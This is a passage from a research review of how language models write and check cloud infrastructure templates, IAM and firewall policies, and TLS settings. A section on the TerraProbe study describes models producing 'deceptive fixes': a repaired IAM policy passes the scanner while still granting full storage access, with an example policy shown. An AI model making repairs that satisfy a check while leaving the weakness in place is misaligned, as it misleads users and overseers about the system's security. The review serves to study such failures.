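On Trivy, however, Claude fell from 56.8% to 49.7% and Gemini from 42.9% to 39.0%. The researchers attribute this to a change in the sample, saying that 64 of Claude's templates and 60 of Gemini's had already passed both scanners and were therefore left out of the second round. That can't be right, because only 35 of Claude's templates and two of Gemini's had passed Checkov.

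Most of the missing templates were probably ones that Terraform no longer accepted after the repair. If so, the drop in templates passing Trivy was real. By these figures, about 198 of the templates Claude had to revise had passed Trivy beforehand, and only 172 passed afterwards. Claude fixed many Checkov findings, but it seems to have broken some templates in doing so.

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* tested a longer loop with a different kind of feedback. A program checked each template's format, then its structure, and tried to deploy it on AWS. Whenever a step failed, the model got the error message and tried again, up to 25 times, with some help from a person. 30% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's templates deployed successfully at the first attempt, and 98% did by the end.

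None of that feedback concerned security, and few of the deployed templates satisfied every Checkov rule. Non-experts follow a very similar loop with a chatbot, pasting in one error after another until the system works. An open port causes no error, so this process does not reveal it.

### Fixes that remove the finding and keep the weakness

Giving the model security findings instead creates a different risk, which is that it changes the template just enough for the scanner to stop complaining. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, looked for such repairs. They gave three models a Terraform file and one Checkov finding, and asked for a minimal patch that left everything else alone. Each model produced 96 repairs, 28 of them for files in which the researchers had planted a single flaw and 68 for real files from public projects. (In ten further cases the model answered that it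 was unable to make the repair.)

The researchers put each repair through five checks:

| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkov no longer reports the original finding | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Checkov reports nothing at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| `terraform validate` accepts the file | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| `terraform plan` succeeds | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
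| The plan can be compared with the original file's plan | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

Alsaid and colleagues treat the drop from 83.3% to 10.4% as their central evidence that clearing a finding is too weak a test. But they told the models not to change anything unrelated, so a file with five other findings would fail the second check even after a perfect repair. The models also didn't cause most of the drop at the planning step, because many of the real files already failed before repair when the test environment couldn't load outside components they depended on.

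The more useful evidence comes from human review of the repairs that reached the last check. Reviewers called a repair a deceptive fix if the finding was gone and the file was valid and could be planned, but the underlying security weakness remained. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

One of the deceptive fixes concerned an IAM policy that allowed every storage action on every resource. In simplified form, the policy began like this:

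```
"Statement": [
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" }
]
```

The model split it into two statements, the first of which names a specific bucket:

```
"Statement": [
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::reports/*" },
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" }
]
```

Suppose the scanner's rule looks for the asterisk only where it used to be. It finds a properly limited statement there and passes the file. AWS, however, adds the "Allow" statements together:

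$$\text{allowed} = \{\text{read files in reports}\} \cup \{\text{any storage action on anything}\} = \{\text{any storage action on anything}\}$$

The program can still read, overwrite and delete every file in the account. A non-expert comparing the two versions would probably prefer the second, because it is longer and mentions the right bucket.

### How common deceptive fixes are

Reviewers found no deceptive fixes in the files with planted flaws. Of the 14 real files per model that they could judge, they found deceptive fixes in ten from Gemini (71%), nine from GPT-4o (64%) and eight from Claude (57%). With so few files, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%.

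The rate of deceptive repairs may be lower. When the researchers supplied some of the missing components, the number of Gemini's real-file repairs that could be compared rose from 14 to 45. The reviewers judged 31 repairs made with those components supplied and found that 28 were sound, three failed to remove the finding, and none were deceptive. If those 31 are the newly comparable files, as seems likely from the counts, Gemini's overall rate is ten in 45, or 22%.

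Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes also involved the same Checkov rule, and sources disagree about what that rule tests. Alsaid and colleagues describe CKV2_AWS_11 as a rule against asterisks in IAM policies. Vargas and colleagues list the same number as a check for network traffic logs, and Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* also describes a rule with a corresponding number as a check for these logs, with low severity. If the number in *TerraProbe* is a misprint, the finding stands, but if the rule really concerns logs, the models were never asked to remove the asterisks, and it would be unfair to call their repairs deceptive. The study is therefore good evidence of how a repair can fool a scanner but weak evidence of how often this happens.

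In the paper's own data, nine of these ten repairs introduced a new Checkov finding, so they can't have passed a full scan, although the paper says several times that all ten passed every automated check. Someone using a scanner could have got a hint that something was wrong by rerunning the whole scan instead of only confirming that the original finding was gone. But a new finding is an unreliable sign of a bad repair, because ten of the 23 sound repairs to planted flaws also introduced one.

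Alsaid and colleagues also offer a short filter that searches the plan for policies still containing the asterisk and report that it catches all nine cases. They suggest, but didn't test, the simpler remedy of telling the model what the rule is for. Their prompt gave the rule's number, its name and the lines it applied to, but didn't say that the program should lose any access it didn't need.

### Asking a model to review the template

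A user who doesn't have a scanner can ask a second model to look for problems. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of scripts for Ansible and a similar tool, Puppet. People had reviewed 430 scripts from GitHub by hand and found security weaknesses in 341. When asked to analyse each script "from a security perspective", GPT-4o caught 42% of the flawed scripts and Gemini caught 51%.

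The models did better on short snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where they caught 80% and 71%. These snippets are closer to what a non-expert would paste in, so the lower figures may understate how well the models would do on a single firewall rule.

A longer prompt had the models identify the tool, list its typical weaknesses, and then check the script and its comments against that list. On the GitHub scripts, this raised ChatGPT's detection rate to about 90% and Gemini's to about 67%. The user didn't need to know any of the weaknesses, so an assistant could apply the prompt automatically to every review.

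Part of that improvement is less valuable because it came from flagging suspicious comments, such as a "TODO" note beside unfinished code. These comments were the weakness in 75 of the 341 flawed scripts. ChatGPT caught seven of the 75 with the plain request and about 72 with the longer prompt, which told it to read the comments. Excluding those scripts, it would have caught about 52% with the plain request. Even with the longer prompt, ChatGPT did badly on excessive administrator rights, which matter far more. In the Ansible scripts, only about one in 15 of its warnings about them was correct.

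What should a user conclude if the reviewer finds nothing? Suppose that half of all scripts are flawed and that the reviewer catches 42% of those and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a script is flawed despite a clean review is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.58}{0.5 \times 0.58 + 0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The review has lowered the risk only from 50% to 37%. A reviewer that caught 90% would lower it to about 9%. Current models are considerably stronger than the two in this study and may well be closer to 90%, but the user would need to know the reviewer's detection rate to tell how much a clean review lowers the risk.

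Detecting a flaw also doesn't repair it. For the GitHub scripts, ChatGPT supplied corrected code in 15% of cases and Gemini in 5%. In most other cases, they gave general recommendations. Advice such as "manage secrets securely" leaves a non-expert to work out how to remove the password from the file.

### Training a model to spot the flaws

For Li, Grella and colleagues (2025), in *GENSIAC*, the answer was to train the model itself. They used a scanner called GLITCH to find about 11,000 scripts with any of nine kinds of weakness, and fine-tuned CodeLlama, an open model from 2023, to mark each weakness with a comment. They scored the result by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of flaws caught):

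$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score for reviewing scripts rose from 0.303 to 0.858, and the score for noticing weaknesses while writing them rose from 0.276 to 0.771. GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 0.592 and 0.549 without the training.

This is a large gain for little effort, but the researchers used the same scanner, GLITCH, to build both the training data and the test. They checked the test scripts by hand and removed the scanner's false alarms, which helped reduce the number of scripts from 270 to 148. They don't describe any such check of the 11,000 training scripts. The test also couldn't show whether the model finds flaws that GLITCH misses. The gains transferred unevenly between tools, and a model trained only on Chef and Puppet scripts barely improved on Ansible.

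The trained model also tends to leave the weakness in place. In one example, it writes a comment telling the user to remove hard-coded secrets and then sets the password to "secret" on the next line. Li and colleagues reasonably point out that many of these weaknesses can't be fixed without information from the user, but a chatbot could ask for that information before writing the script.

A reviewer can also sound expert while being wrong. Li and colleagues list several weaknesses that the untrained models found and GLITCH doesn't cover. One is a folder with the permission code 0755. CodeLlama said this code would let any user on the system write to the folder, but it lets other users read the folder and only the owner write to it. The researchers presented CodeLlama's explanation as a success. If security researchers can miss such an error, a non-expert has little chance of catching it.

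### What a clean result can assure a non-expert

A scan is most useful for specific, well-known mistakes. If a scanner has a rule against opening port 22 to the world and reports no violation, the user can be fairly confident that the scanned file doesn't contain that mistake in its ordinary form. However, the file may not describe everything that is running. A port somebody opened by hand on the provider's website won't appear in it.

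No general rule can establish what the owner wanted, and Lovable's early scan had the same problem. Giving a model better technical knowledge doesn't solve it either. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, gave a model reference material about Terraform, which raised the share of templates passing technical checks to 75.3%. But the templates stopped getting closer to what the user had asked for while still well short of a full match.

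A second model has an advantage over a scanner because it can consider intent if the user explains it. A non-expert can write "Only my own program should read these files," and the model can compare that with the policy. But the second model may not be very independent of the first. When ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same Stack Overflow questions, their code was about 73% similar by a simple text measure, and each model's code was only about 41% similar to the answer the asker had accepted. Two models that write similar code may also overlook the same problems, although the researchers didn't test that.

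Someone who can't judge a scan's findings can sensibly start with those that would let a stranger log in, read data or gain administrator rights, and ask what fixing each of the others would protect against before changing anything. Zero findings is a poor goal for this user because it takes more rounds of edits that they can't check, often to add logs that nobody will read, and each round could break the template or hide a serious weakness from the scanner.

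## Firewall rules and cloud permissions written from a plain-language request

A scanner can't tell what a system's owner wants, and an assistant often can't either, because the owner hasn't said. Take the request "let my app read the files". It leaves open which account the app uses, which files it needs, where it will connect from and when the access should end. This IAM policy satisfies the request however the owner meant it:

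```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*" } ] }
```

"Version" is the edition of AWS's policy language, not the date of this policy. "Effect" makes the statement a permission. The two asterisks allow every action on everything in the account, so an app that only needs to read files could also create new administrators. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AWS has more than 20,000 actions.

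A least-privilege version might look like this:

```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-files/invoices/*",
      "Condition": {
        "IpAddress": { "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.25/32" },
        "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2027-04-01T00:00:00Z" }
      } } ] }
```

- The "Action" line lets the app open a file whose name it knows, but not change, delete or list files.
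- The "Resource" line covers only the "invoices" folder in the bucket "acme-files".
- The "Condition" line introduces two tests, and a request must pass both.
- The "IpAddress" line accepts requests only from the server at 203.0.113.25.
- The "DateLessThan" line ends the access when April 2027 begins.

The policy applies to whichever user or program the owner attaches it to, and that choice is not written in the policy itself. If three programs share the account it is attached to, all three can read the invoices.

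Every restriction here is a guess about what the owner needs. An app that displays a list of files also needs `s3:ListBucket`, and the app loses access if the server's address changes. The owner would notice either mistake, but not the excess access in the version with two asterisks.

### Where a new firewall rule goes in the list

The order of statements in an IAM policy makes no difference, because a matching "Deny" always overrides an "Allow". Many firewalls instead check their rules in order, from top to bottom, and apply the first match.

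Suppose an office uses the addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.255.255, and its guest Wi-Fi uses those that begin with 10.0.9. The firewall protects a file server at 10.0.1.5 with two rules:

```
10  deny   from 10.0.9.0/24  to 10.0.1.5
20  deny   from any          to any
```

The owner asks an assistant to "let everyone in the office open the file server", and it writes a new rule:

```
    allow  from 10.0.0.0/16  to 10.0.1.5
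```

The effect depends on where the rule goes:

| Position of the new rule | Staff can open the server | Guests can open the server |
|---|---|---|
| Above rule 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Between rules 10 and 20 | Yes | No |
| Below rule 20 | No | No |

Suppose someone requests a firewall rule that lets "everyone in the office" reach the company's files. If the new rule goes at the bottom of the list, below a rule that blocks access, the staff will be locked out and complain. Putting it at the top prevents those complaints but also lets any visitor with the Wi-Fi password reach the files. The request leaves unclear whether "everyone in the office" includes visitors, so even a rule with no technical mistakes depends on a guess.

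Overlapping rules are common in professionally run networks. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,088 access lists (ordered lists like the one above) from a university campus. In 37.7% of them, at least two rules matched some of the same traffic but treated it differently. Leaving out pairs in which one rule covers a narrower case of the other lowered the share to 18.6%. But the guest Wi-Fi conflict is of that type, so the lower figure may exclude some real ambiguities. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of 237 lists had overlaps, and 48 of those had more than 20.

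### Rules that are valid but wrong

Models have become much better at writing individual rules. In 2023, Mondal, Tang and colleagues found in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* that GPT-4 alone did "very badly", making serious errors in syntax, in how the routers connected to each other, and in what the configuration did. Checking programs could send most of these errors back to the model automatically, but the researchers still needed one human prompt for every ten automated ones when translating a configuration between two brands of router, and one for every six when several routers had to follow a common policy.

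In the 2025 study, GPT-4 wrote each new rule correctly on the first attempt. The system requested one rule at a time and gave the model examples to follow. But the system still had to ask the user 17 questions about where to put new rules in 14 lists of routing rules on three routers. The researchers call their system a toy demonstration, and they tested it on a small network.

A valid rule can also fail to do its job. In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten security specialists judged rules for an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and raises an alert when traffic matches a known attack. DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model from 2025, wrote the rules. About 85% of its rules compiled, often after automatic correction, but the specialists judged only 37.5% of those they saw to be correct. More than 70% of the time, they would not have deployed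 the rule unchanged. The researchers had already filtered out hallucinated rules, so an unfiltered sample would probably have done worse.

One rule monitored port 22 for a program that uses port 2222. Another checked for attacks on Windows file sharing, but its alert message described an attack on SSH. The specialists complained most often that rules were too general and would raise alerts about ordinary traffic.

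The four most experienced specialists rejected the rules in 11 of 16 judgements. In the smallest test network, 70% of verdicts were negative, but for one rule in the most complex network, 60% were positive, and reviewers were less confident. The researchers suspect that people struggled to check that rule against so much information, though the rule may have been better. If they did struggle, approval from a less experienced reviewer means little. The study covered only ten people and a handful of rules, too few to show which explanation is right.

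### How closely generated permissions match the request

Researchers can mathematically compare a generated access policy with a correct one. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), Vatsa, Patel and Eiers took 47 AWS policies, most of them from user forums, and had an engineer describe each one loosely in English. GPT-4 then wrote a policy from each description. Most of the generated policies allowed some requests that the original denied and denied others that the original allowed. The researchers inspected these policies and found them too broad, which they attributed to the imprecise descriptions.

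When the engineer instead wrote lines such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/", GPT-4 matched the original more closely in most cases. That format requires the writer to name the user, the action and the bucket, which are the details missing from "let my app read the files".

A model much newer than GPT-4 still makes such errors. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6-Luna to turn 200 written requirements into policies in Cedar, an access-control language from AWS. Its policy allowed exactly the right requests in 132 cases (66%). The requirements were more explicit than real ones, since the researchers had generated them from complete specifications.

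The errors can be worse when the model must also choose which kinds of user and record the policy distinguishes. On 208 access requests based on a medical records system's written requirements, GPT-6-Luna defined such broad categories that it could express 189 of the requests, but it decided only 51 of those 189 correctly.

This problem remains even after a model is trained to write valid policies. *RAISE* (2026) describes a small open model whose Cedar policies were almost all valid after it was trained on correct examples. But for about a third of the requests in the next stage of training, every policy it wrote failed a check of what the policy allowed.

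### Permissions derived from the program's code

Some of the missing details are in the app itself. IAM Policy Autopilot, a free tool from AWS, reads a program's source code and works out the permissions it needs without using a language model:

1. It finds each call to an AWS service, such as `client.put_object(...)`, which uploads a file.
2. It looks up which permissions that call requires. These include indirect ones, such as permission to generate an encryption key when the bucket is encrypted.
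3. It writes the policy and records which line of code led to each permission.

The tool always produces the same policy for the same code unless AWS updates its reference data. Filieri and colleagues, who all work for AWS, tested it on ten small programs, each written in four languages. Its policies were sufficient for nine of the ten. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a policy that would let each program run. Only 25% of its policies worked. The others often failed because they contained placeholders instead of bucket names. When the researchers told Claude to fill in the placeholders and use an asterisk for any unknown value, 90% worked.

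This shows how over-broad permissions can arise without anybody asking for them, since asterisks are an easy way to make "access denied" messages stop.

The researchers also counted how many actions each policy allowed, compared with the fewest that would let the program run:

| Source of the policy | Actions allowed, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1.5 times |
| IAM Policy Autopilot | 2.2 to 4.4 times, depending on the language |
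| AWS's ready-made policies | 51 times |

Claude's policies were tighter than the tool's on this measure, but not on a larger chatbot application, where the tool's policies worked for 11 of 12 components. There, Claude's policies allowed 1.4 times as many actions as the tool's when Claude could use asterisks, and the developers' own policies allowed 1.6 times as many. The paper's abstract describes the tool's policies as having "about 60% fewer permissions" than the developers', but a ratio of 1.6 means about 38% fewer.

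Developers grant excess permissions too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined real cloud applications made up of separate functions and found that only 6.6% of them gave functions their own policies, as AWS recommends for least privilege.

All these counts cover actions, not resources, where the tool is weakest. For a program that uploads files to one bucket, the tool wrote a policy that allows uploads to any bucket, because the bucket's name isn't in the code and the program receives it only when it runs. For "let my app read the files", the tool can therefore work out what "read" requires but often not which files the owner means. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026), the tool can now use Terraform files to write less permissive policies, which helps only if the owner has described the buckets in Terraform.

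A coding assistant can call AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot and then fill in the missing names itself. The tool's download page warns that an assistant may change the policy this way and tells users to review the result, so a non-expert must again judge a policy they can't read.

### What a proof can and can't establish

Mathematical tools can read the policy for them. Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, translates AWS policies into logical formulas. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for a request that one policy allows and another denies:

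$$\text{new access} = \text{allowed by the new policy} \setminus \text{allowed by the old policy}$$

A solver can compare the old and new policies by searching for a request that only the new one allows. If it proves that no such request exists, the change grants no new access. AWS explains that a simulator tests individual requests, whereas Zelkova analyzes all possible ones. Comparing policies this way would expose the deceptive fix in *TerraProbe*, because the "repaired" policy allows exactly what the original did.

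A proof still needs something to compare the policy with. To prove that a policy is safe, the solver has to show that

$$\text{allowed by the policy} \subseteq \text{intended by the owner}$$

and the owner has supplied only a sentence about files. In a demonstration of a paid check for new access, AWS adds storage permissions to a policy, and the check correctly reports that the change grants new access. The user must then decide whether that was the intention. A non-expert who asked for new access will naturally expect to see some, and may approve it without noticing that it covers too much.

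AutoCedar shows how a wrong policy can pass a proof. The system first breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer approves each one. The system uses these conditions to calculate the minimum set of requests that the policy must allow and the maximum set that it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against both limits.

In one example, a musician's app should let members of her band download her new album. If the system records "band member" as a simple label on each user, members of any band can download it, and no later check will find the mistake. The system matched the correct policy for 178 of the 200 requirements, compared with 132 for the model alone. For another 19, it produced policies that passed every check but were wrong. In 17 of those, the floor included access that should have been denied, so the solver would have rejected the correct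 policy as too strict.

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), Vatsa, Hall and Eiers call the underlying difficulty the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". If the owner can give a complete, unambiguous specification, ordinary software can turn it into a policy without a language model, but if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's interpretation against.

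People can often judge a particular case even if they couldn't write the general rule. The office owner can't write an access list but knows whether visitors should see the company's files. AWS designed its Access Analyzer service around this ability. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that few customers can state their security requirements formally, so the service works out what the policies allow and asks customers which access they intended.

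Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested whether such summaries help. They gave 41 people, mostly software engineers and graduate students, a policy with several narrow statements and one that opened every storage bucket. Only 25 people correctly listed what the policy allowed from its code alone, but all 41 did with a short summary that a program had derived mathematically from the policy. Everyone saw the code first, so practice explains some of the gain, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the number only to 33. The summaries used file-path patterns, which a non-expert would need put into plainer words.

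A language model's own explanation is a poor substitute for a derived summary. The same researchers asked models whether a policy would allow or deny particular requests, half of which it allowed. The reasoning models were right only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When to ask instead of warn

Mondal and colleagues' 2025 system, Clarify, finds an example that two positions in a rule list would treat differently and asks the user which outcome they want. Applied to the file server, the question could be:

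> A visitor on your guest Wi-Fi tries to open the file server. What should happen?
>
> **A.** The visitor can open it, just like your staff.
>
> **B.** The visitor stays blocked. Your staff can open it.

The assistant puts the new rule above rule 10 if the owner chooses A and between the two existing rules if the owner chooses B, so the owner doesn't need to know about rule order.

The assistant could instead apply the rule with a warning such as "This may conflict with existing rules, so review their order." The warning is accurate, but the owner lacks the knowledge to act on it. If they ignore it, whether visitors get in depends on where the assistant happened to put the rule.

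Longer lists don't require many more questions. If the new rule overlaps with n existing rules, there are n + 1 positions that could matter, and each answer can rule out about half of them:

$$\text{questions needed} \leq \lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

Even 100 overlapping rules would take at most seven questions. (The prototype handles only the top and bottom of the list, so this is a property of the method that the researchers haven't yet put into practice.)

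A question is more useful than a warning when the likely interpretations give different people access and the owner knows which one is right. Both conditions usually hold for questions about people and purposes, but rarely for technical details. An office manager can say whether visitors count as part of the office, or whether the app should see the payroll folder as well as the invoices. Clarify's example shows the user a network route with a "local preference" and a "metric", which a network engineer can interpret but an office manager can't. An assistant also shouldn't ask a non-expert whether the app needs `s3:ListBucket`, because a tool can usually work that out from the code.

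For "let my app read the files", the assistant may need to ask only which folders the app should be able to open. It can work out the action from the code and create a separate account for the app without asking. It could mention that the access has no end date, since few owners of a permanent app would want one. Asking about all four details would take longer and might lead people to click through without reading.

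Automatic filters can't replace the question. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) proposes screening generated rules for obvious dangers, such as letting any address reach any other. That would stop the firewall equivalent of the policy with two asterisks, but it would probably pass the file-server rule wherever it was placed, because that rule names a limited range of addresses and a single server.

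The case for asking still rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Mondal and colleagues say their system needs much more testing with real network operators, and in AutoCedar's accuracy tests another model stood in for the reviewer who approves each condition. Neither study shows how well non-experts answer such questions. Someone in a hurry may choose whichever option sounds more permissive, so the options should state who gains access, as the ones above do.

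An assistant also can't ask about the conflict with rule 10 unless it has the current rule list. A chatbot given only the owner's request should first ask the owner to paste in the list, while an agent with access to the firewall can read it directly.

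## TLS and web server settings, where correct advice goes out of date

An assistant that sets up TLS rarely has to ask what the owner wants, because nearly everyone who runs a public website wants strong encryption and proof that visitors have reached the right server. But the correct settings change every few years, and old tutorials stay online, where people copy them and models train on them.

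### A short web server file

This nginx file sets up a small website. Most of it comes from Vershinin's *NGINX Post-Quantum TLS*, with a redirect added and some lines left out:

```
server {
    listen 80;                  # unencrypted visitors arrive here
    server_name www.example.com;
    return 301 https://$host$request_uri;   # redirect them
}

server {
    listen 443 ssl;             # encrypted visitors arrive here
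    server_name www.example.com;

    # The certificate, which is public
    ssl_certificate     /etc/letsencrypt/live/www.example.com/fullchain.pem;
    # Its private key, which must stay secret
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/letsencrypt/live/www.example.com/privkey.pem;

    # Protocol versions the server accepts
    ssl_protocols TLSv1.2 TLSv1.3;

    # Cipher suites it accepts from visitors using TLS 1.2
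    ssl_ciphers ECDHE-ECDSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256:ECDHE-RSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256;

    # Tell browsers to use only the encrypted site from now on
    add_header Strict-Transport-Security "max-age=31536000" always;
}
```

The certificate ties the site's name to its key and is signed by a certificate authority, such as the free service Let's Encrypt. The file "fullchain.pem" holds this certificate and the others that link its signature to an authority the browser already trusts. A cipher suite is a set of algorithms for encrypting traffic and detecting tampering.

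The last setting, HSTS, makes a visitor's browser refuse the unencrypted site for a year (31,536,000 seconds). Vershinin's version extends this to every subdomain, which would cut visitors off from any forgotten subdomain without a certificate. An assistant should ask about other subdomains before adding that option, because the owner can't quickly undo it in browsers that have already received it.

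The file has no line for key exchange, the step in which the browser and server agree on a secret key, so nginx uses its encryption library's default.

### How trained people did before assistants

*I Have No Idea What I'm Doing* (Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues, 2017) describes a December 2015 study in which 28 students each had two hours to set up TLS on an Apache web server securely enough to pass an audit. The students had taken security courses and scored highest on an entry quiz, and 17 had configured TLS before. The researchers ran their own certificate authority to make getting a certificate easy. They graded the results using the criteria of SSL Labs, a free online test.

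Six students earned an A or A−, 16 earned a B, two earned a C, and four had no working set-up when time ran out. None of those four had configured TLS before. (The paper's text gives 15 Bs, but its results table lists 16.)

Most of the students' trouble was with the certificate. Nineteen had to redo their certificate request, and 14 had entered the site's name incorrectly. Only five installed the full chain of certificates. Fifteen of the 16 B grades came with a warning about an incomplete chain, which caps the grade at B, so a missing file limited these students' grades more than weak encryption did. Only two servers accepted RC4, a broken cipher.

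Students visited an average of 60 websites, and those who got as far as choosing cipher suites copied them from search results without questioning them. Nineteen complained about a lack of good tutorials, and students reported finding tutorials that were outdated or wrong.

This baseline is now old. Let's Encrypt and Certbot, a program that obtains and installs certificates, have automated much of the work, as Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot*. Non-experts are now less likely to get stuck requesting a certificate, but they can still copy an outdated setting.

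### Settings that used to be right

Many outdated configuration files are available to copy. *Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* (2026) collected 8,443 nginx files from public projects on GitHub. Of the 5,982 TLS set-ups in them, 21.8% still allowed TLS 1.0 or 1.1, which have both been formally retired. Among set-ups with their own cipher list, 37.6% included a weak cipher. About 43% had placeholder site names such as "localhost", which suggests that many were templates or tutorials. This makes the files a poor guide to live websites, but they are probably a fair sample of what models learn from.

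Some advice has gone out of date only recently:

| Old advice | What changed | Result of following it now |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the certificate by hand once a year | New certificates last at most 200 days since 15 March 2026 | The certificate expires months early and browsers warn visitors away |
| Turn on OCSP stapling with Let's Encrypt | Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 | The setting does nothing |
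| Pin the site's keys with HPKP | Most browsers removed it | Most browsers ignore it |
| List the accepted key exchange methods | A quantum-resistant method became standard in August 2026 | The server refuses the new method and still works |

The maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate was 398 days until March 2026. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the later cuts, to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Certificate issuers and browser makers approved the change with no votes against. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), one reason was that the facts in a certificate become less reliable with age. Someone who installed a certificate in April 2026 and set a yearly reminder to renew it would have had an expired certificate by mid-November. AI assistants should now suggest automatic renewal instead of renewal by hand.

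OCSP let browsers ask an issuer whether it had revoked a certificate, and stapling let the server attach the answer. Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt closed the service mainly because those requests revealed which websites people were visiting. A leftover stapling line is harmless, but Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* warned that certificate requests with the related "Must Staple" option would fail from May 2025. Other issuers kept their own timetables. Google Trust Services postponed the change to May 2026 after customers asked for more time, according to its *October 2025* (2025). Whether stapling is useful therefore depends on the issuer as well as the date.

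Users can also introduce outdated advice themselves. *SSL/TLS Configuration Advisor*, an undated ready-made prompt for AI assistants, includes an example request for OCSP stapling with a Let's Encrypt certificate.

HPKP made browsers accept only particular keys for a site. The students' grading scheme marked it "Yay!", but *SSL/TLS server configuration for maximum security* notes that an administrator who lost the keys could break the site with no way to recover.

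### A hardening line that now weakens the server

Key exchange is the most troubling case because an outdated setting causes no visible failure. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if a powerful enough quantum computer is built. The new method, X25519MLKEM768, combines an established key exchange with a quantum-resistant one, so the attacker has to break both. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026), the standard that defines the method, marks it as recommended.

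The encryption library OpenSSL has offered it by default since version 3.5. But for years, security guides told people to add a line like this:

```
ssl_ecdh_curve X25519:secp384r1:prime256v1;
```

The line replaces the default list, so the server refuses any method the line leaves out. When Vershinin added it to a test server, the connection fell back from the new method to the old one. nginx's syntax check still passed, no warning appeared in the log, and the site worked.

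Vershinin's simplest remedy is to delete the line, so that the server follows the library's default as it improves. This helps only if nginx was built with OpenSSL 3.5 or later. In 2015, by contrast, 12 of the students named weak defaults as a serious pitfall. People writing tutorials then had good reason to override the defaults, and a model trained on those tutorials may still do so now that the defaults are better.

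How much this matters depends on the data. A login cookie that expires tonight will be useless to someone who decrypts it in 15 years, but a clinic's records might still be useful. Many servers don't yet support the new kind of key exchange. Red Sift's *Post quantum key establishment ten years later* cites figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that about 71% of the human traffic reaching it uses the new exchange, but only about 11% of the websites' own servers support it.

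### Little direct evidence about assistants

Nobody seems to have published a test of the TLS or web server files that assistants write. *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code* (2025) comes fairly close. It used a security checklist to assess web apps written by five assistants, including the headers their servers send, but an app's own code usually doesn't set the certificate or protocol versions. In Mousavi and colleagues' 2026 experiment, developers set up TLS with and without an assistant, but in programs that connect to a server, not on the server itself.

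More is known about outdated programming functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models used retired functions 25% to 38% of the time across eight Python libraries. Current models may do better, but their training data can't include changes made after they were trained. Users have less chance of correcting an outdated key exchange list, because it never causes an error, whereas a retired function often does eventually.

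*LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models are unreliable about where their own knowledge ends, and that several have more than one partial cutoff, so their warnings about old knowledge may be inaccurate. A general reminder that the advice could be out of date may not help much. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which users asked for code for the latest version of a library. In three of them, the model mentioned its training cutoff and then made suggestions anyway. A warning that names the setting that may be out of date would be more useful, such as "OCSP stapling depends on your certificate issuer, so check that yours still supports it."

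Web access should help an assistant by letting it look up current guidance. But *When LLMs Lag Behind* warns that a model given the correct documentation may not follow it when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

Encryption is often missing from systems that people set up themselves. In April 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues found 320,102 self-hosted AI services reachable from the internet (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). About 130,000 of them (over 40%) used plain, unencrypted HTTP, and more than 210,000 had a missing or generic certificate name such as "localhost". These groups probably overlap heavily, since a service without TLS has no certificate to name.

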